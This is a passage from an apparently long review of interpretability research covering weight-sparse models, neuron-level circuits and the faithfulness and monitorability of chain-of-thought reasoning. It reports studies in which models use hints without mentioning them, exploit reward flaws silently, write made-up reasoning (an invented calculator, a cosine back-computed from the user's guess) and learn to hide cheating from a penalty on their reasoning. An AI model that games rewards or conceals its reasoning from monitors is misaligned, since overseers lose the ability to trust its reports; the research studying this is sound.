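| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
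| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models lead on every test, and their lead grows as the tests get stricter. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The study's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the table's columns.

The gap is clearer than the exact percentages, because the rates changed by up to 30 points when a different language model wrote the rules, but the four models stayed in the same order. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in a sparse model are interpretable, counting the zeros. That is true but not very informative, since about 99% of the weights in the code model are zero and would count as interpretable whatever the other weights did.

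Most of the rules concern a single token or its immediate neighbours. One neuron responded to numbers, for instance, and its nine incoming weights handled separate cases such as one-digit and two-digit numbers. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what effect it has. They also can't express conditions such as "inside an unfinished quotation", so some weights may have failed only because their role was hard to express as a rule. For ordinary models, a low score may partly reflect the choice to examine single weights, because very many weights act together in those models.

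### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Sparse training may not be worthwhile if ordinary models already have sparse circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because of how they tested them. Earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. Analyzing the neurons individually gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

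The rest of the improvement came from a better way of ranking neurons. For each input, the researchers treated attention weights and other non-linear steps as fixed multipliers, much as B-cos models do. Calculating how much each neuron contributes to the output then takes little compute.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, "are" should get a higher logit than "is". Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average. If it is 3.8 when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4.0, or 0.95. If it is 0.2 when everything *except* the circuit works normally, its completeness is 0.2/4.0, or 0.05, and as with sufficiency, a low score is good. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, as good as the features of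 a sparse autoencoder.

For the Dallas question in Llama, the method picked out 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas. Changing a group's activations changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, turning a single neuron up or down could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

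One of the researchers who replied to Drori suspected, but had not checked, that the same flaw affects this work, since its scores also come from fixing most of the network at average values. The flaw may be less serious here because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by estimated contribution rather than searching for the best-performing set. Their experiments on the Dallas question also changed neurons in the complete model.

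#### One job per neuron

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the much broader claim that the original evidence for superposition was misread. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to establish that evidence. According to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. Other neurons seem to have started with one meaning and later gained related ones. One that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

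A neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things, so Cammarata treats them as two separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. The second choice matters because a person who knows that a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" can find a connection afterwards, but might have found one for many other pairs too.

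Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from the same company, rely more on prediction. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts to zero for each token, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers gave the descriptions to another model to see what it could do with them:

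- It could tell passages where the neuron is strongly active from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what was possible to undo.
- It could write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

The comparison with random text is fairly easy, because a neuron for Colorado is rarely active in such text, so even a vague description would be enough. Imitating the activations is much harder, because it requires getting the strength right at each token. The result applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

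Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest judging a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes "John" more likely, which is correct for both John the Ripper and the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so correctly interpreting one neuron may reveal little about how the model recalls the fact.

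Readable neurons already have some practical use. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons were usually worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

#### How many neurons does one token need?

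Critics object more to the conclusion than to the descriptions. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the strongest models work. That figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, since a person can name nearly every neuron in a model without knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

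The number of neurons involved supports the critics. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group writing as inneratom-ai, applied Goodfire's test to 23 models. The group kept only the strongest activations for each token and counted how many a model needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count still rose because the largest model has many more neurons.

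| Family of ordinary models | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days to read all 286,000 for a single token. Studying one behaviour requires far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement, but Arora and colleagues admit that even a reasonably complete circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily.

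inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left one expert, which is active for every token, out of the test. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent clarity came from the router. A neuron that only ever receives one kind of token will look selective, and neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead. They had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on which token it receives.

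If Tigges and colleagues are right, people don't need a special architecture to get units they can name, which weakens one argument for sparse training. Another argument, that sparse training produces smaller circuits, still stands. Gao and colleagues had already counted individual neurons in their ordinary models, and the circuits there were still 16 times as large as in their weight-sparse models. But those ordinary models were small and of an older design, and Arora and colleagues suspect that newer feed-forward blocks, which multiply two signals in each neuron, have made activations sparser. Nobody has yet compared a weight-sparse model with a modern ordinary one on the same tasks, using a circuit search that both sides would accept as faithful.

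## Can a model's written reasoning serve as its explanation?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, called a chain of thought, and it requires no concept labels or special architecture. Tracing a few neurons through a model, by comparison, can take a researcher hours.

Written reasoning can also reasonably be called a built-in explanation. In the earlier egg problem, a shop has 5 crates of 12 eggs and sells 10. The model writes "5 crates hold 60 eggs" and then "So 50 are left". When it computes "50", its attention layers can use the "60" from a few tokens earlier. If a researcher changes "60" to "80" before the model continues, a model that relies on the written step will answer 70. If the model writes its explanation after the answer, changing the explanation can't change that answer.

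But the attention layers can also draw on the question. The architecture doesn't force the model to use the written "60", so it might recompute the total inside its layers and still answer 50. The written step would then have no effect on the result.

The written steps can also determine the answer but leave out the reason for it. Suppose the user adds "I think it's 40", and the model writes that ten more eggs probably broke in transit. Deleting the sentence about the broken eggs would change the answer, so the model did use its written reasoning. But a reader couldn't tell from that reasoning that the user's guess led the model to add the broken eggs.

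### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers look for missing reasons by adding something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions its effect. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) used this method on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the options in the prompt's worked examples were reordered so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

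The explanations changed to fit the answer. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model wrote that such shots are part of soccer, but with it, the model wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and called the sentence implausible. Either explanation might convince a reader who saw only that one.

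Those models wrote a few sentences when prompted to. Later reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write much longer chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours option A or metadata containing the answer. They counted a hint as used if adding it switched the model's answer to the hinted one, and corrected for switches due to chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

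Further reinforcement learning on the correctness of answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Chen and colleagues also built training environments with an exploitable flaw: choosing a hinted wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

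With a rate of 25%, the reasoning in the other 75% of cases could still be true. The model may have worked through the question properly and used the hint only to decide between close options. But a reader usually couldn't have told from the text whether the hint mattered.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Whether a model uses its written steps at all is a separate matter, and researchers test it by changing the steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made four kinds of change:

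- They cut the reasoning off early and asked for the answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced it with a row of dots of similar length, to see whether the extra computation was enough to help.

The dots didn't improve accuracy and the rewording didn't reduce it, so the benefit seemed to come from what the steps meant. How much the model depended on them varied a lot between tasks. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

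These experiments measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, so the model that invents broken eggs would score well. They could also give too low a score to a model that corrects an inserted mistake. Sun therefore includes a framework for checking whether measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are reliable.

### Comparing the text with the computation

Tracing features inside the model allows a more direct comparison between its explanation and its computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced features did not follow this procedure, which is how people explain addition in the texts the model learned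 from.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the same research, describes three cases in which the model wrote out its reasoning. On a simple problem, the written steps matched the traced ones. On a harder problem without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, but the trace showed that it had guessed.

In the remaining case, the user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and to check the user's suggested answer of 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. According to the trace, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by five. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. Each written step followed from the one before, so someone checking only the logic would have found no error.

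These are single examples from a small model, and the tracing relies on an approximate substitute for that model. Still, they show that the same model can write an accurate account of one calculation and a made-up account of another in the same confident style.

### Why hard problems leave a trace

A written account can be useful even if it omits things, and the best argument for this comes from the architecture. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a transformer has to write down intermediate results once a problem is hard enough. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a model with 32 layers can perform at most 32 layer steps in a row before it outputs a token. That token is then fed back into the bottom layer, so the next pass can use the result. After 100 tokens, the longest possible sequence is about 3,200 steps. The text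 therefore works as memory for long calculations, and a model that left out the steps would probably fail.

In the hint experiments, using a remark like "the answer is A" takes hardly any computation, so the model can do so without writing about it. Planning how to break into a server without setting off an alarm takes much more, and some of the plan would probably appear in the text. The model could still write down every technical step and leave out its motive.

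*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, tested what a monitor, usually a second language model that looks for misbehaviour, can learn from a model's written reasoning. Three kinds of test checked whether the reasoning reveals the effect of a change to the prompt, the process that led to the answer, or a property of the output such as a security flaw. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning usually revealed more. The study concluded that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable.

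A monitor also doesn't need a full explanation. If a model writes that it will edit the test file because it can't fix the bug, an engineer has good reason to inspect the file, even if the text omits everything else that influenced the model. The inspection then provides separate evidence. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because either an honest model or one that omits its reasons could have written it.

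### Reasoning that stays in the layers

The architectural argument depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that amount is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without a chain of thought, and controllability, the ability to shape the reasoning on request, for instance by keeping a subject out of it.

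Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that *can* leave out its reasoning may still write it. But OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

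draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and adds a concern about architecture. A looped transformer runs a hidden state through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. With four loops, a stack of 32 layers could perform 128 layer steps in a row without writing anything. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a design. The post asks all frontier laboratories to publish how their models' text prediction relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

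Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models also indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

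A model's controllability can go unnoticed for a while. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a controllability test than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

#### When the words stop being English

Even written reasoning can become hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines why some chains of thought fill up with odd or apparently meaningless wording. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct, so a chain of thought that leads to the right answer earns the same reward whether or not it is in plain English. The paper proves that such training allows the language to drift without limit, whereas supervised training, which rewards the model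 for reproducing given texts, does not.

In experiments, the drift appeared when the model was learning to solve new kinds of problem, but not when training only drew out abilities it already had. The paper also proves that a designer can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. This suggests a trade-off between readable reasoning and performance on the hardest tasks, although the proof doesn't show how large the loss would be in practice. Strange wording is a separate problem from unfaithfulness. A private shorthand could record the model's steps accurately, and the false account of the cosine was written in ordinary English.

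#### Reading the unwritten steps

Lindsey's team is now putting more effort into inspecting models' internal activations to monitor what the models don't write. One of its tools, the Jacobian lens, turns a hidden state from the middle of the model into a list of words. It does this using estimates of how a small change in the hidden state would affect later outputs, averaged over many positions in many texts. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good readout would include "Texas" before the model had written anything.

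Some positions produce very noisy estimates that distort the average. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore sort the hidden states at each layer into clusters, make a separate estimate for each cluster, and combine these estimates with learned weights that mostly remove the noisy ones. The new version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary. The method is also post-hoc, so its word lists still need testing.

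### When training grades the explanation

If a model is penalised for writing that it is about to cheat, it can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about cheating less, and the second may be easier to learn.

Google described such a case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. According to figures Cheng quotes from the model's safety card, words related to such cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%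 to 36.4%.

The 61% figure overstates how far open cheating fell because it is based on word counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the signs in its solutions. The number it discussed in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, still most of the total, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

This makes clean reasoning weaker evidence that a solution is honest. If one solution in ten is a shortcut and honest solutions never mention cheating, then at the start of training a solution with clean reasoning has a 1.2% chance of being a shortcut. The chance rises to 3.9% when 36.4% of shortcuts come with reasoning that doesn't mention cheating.

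The training run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. Similarly, when Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to gender words, their classifiers kept using those words with almost no attention on them.

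Less training pressure on written reasoning may do less damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less informative, and its policy is still to avoid grading chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of this evidence, concluded that it removed 80% of the additional concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

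#### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks good. They reward a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output, which is the average of

log [ p(output given the reasoning) / p(output) ]

Suppose a refusal has a probability of 0.5 before anyone reads the reasoning. If the reasoning raises this to 0.9 and the model refuses, the value is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the reasoning leaves the probability at 0.5, the value is zero. The reward needs no labels or monitor, so the model isn't learning to get past a particular monitor.

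Bakker and Anwar tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses from the reasoning.

However, reasoning can be informative about a model's answer without explaining it. A model could earn the reward by starting its reasoning with "Well" before every unsafe answer and "So" before every safe one, much as a rationale selector can encode the label in the words it selects. The improvement in monitoring is some evidence against this, since an ordinary monitor couldn't decode the signal. But predicting the output from the reasoning is easier than finding out what caused the output.

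### Training a model to describe itself

All of this reasoning is a by-product of solving the task. A model could instead learn to answer questions about its own internals, with researchers checking the answers against experiments. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three kinds of question, each with its own source of correct answers:

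- **What does a feature respond to?** The answers were existing descriptions of features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model.
- **What happens if an activation changes?** The researchers replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded how the output changed.
- **Which parts of the input matter?** They removed part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became.

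The last question is close to the one in the hint experiments, except that the model now gets direct training on the right answer.

For the feature questions, the researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B. They fed a feature's vector into a second copy of the model (the explainer) as though it were a word, and trained the explainer to write the feature's description. They then tested it on 1,550 new features. A language model compared each description with the existing one, and another test measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. The last column of the table shows results from the prediction test on complete hidden states, which the explainers had not trained on. All scores are out of 100.

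| Explainer | Match with existing description | Predicting a feature's activity | Predicting a hidden state's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

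Training clearly helped the model describe new features. With only 0.8% of the training data, it did as well as copying the description of the most similar known feature. On complete hidden states, the gain over the untrained model was much smaller, though that model kept the best of five attempts.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because a model generally learns to explain itself better than other models, even larger ones, learn to explain it. They report the same pattern for the other two kinds of question. But the older Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. The 70-billion-parameter model also improved from 63.9 to 74.1 on the first test after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' hidden states. The advantage may therefore come from having similar hidden states,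 which a closely related model also has, rather than from anything like introspection. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more similar they were to the model under study.

The descriptions also inherit the faults of their training data. The existing feature descriptions scored 43.3 on predicting activity, slightly below the trained model's 45.1, so even a description that matched them perfectly would describe the feature only roughly. The answers about changed activations and deleted words are more reliable because they come from experiments on the model itself.

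Even an accurate description is a separate output, like that of the probe on the film-review classifier. Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained only the explainer, so the original model's predictions don't depend on what the explainer writes. A trained explainer can quickly suggest which of a thousand prompts contain a hint that affected the model's prediction, and a researcher can then delete those hints and rerun the model to check.
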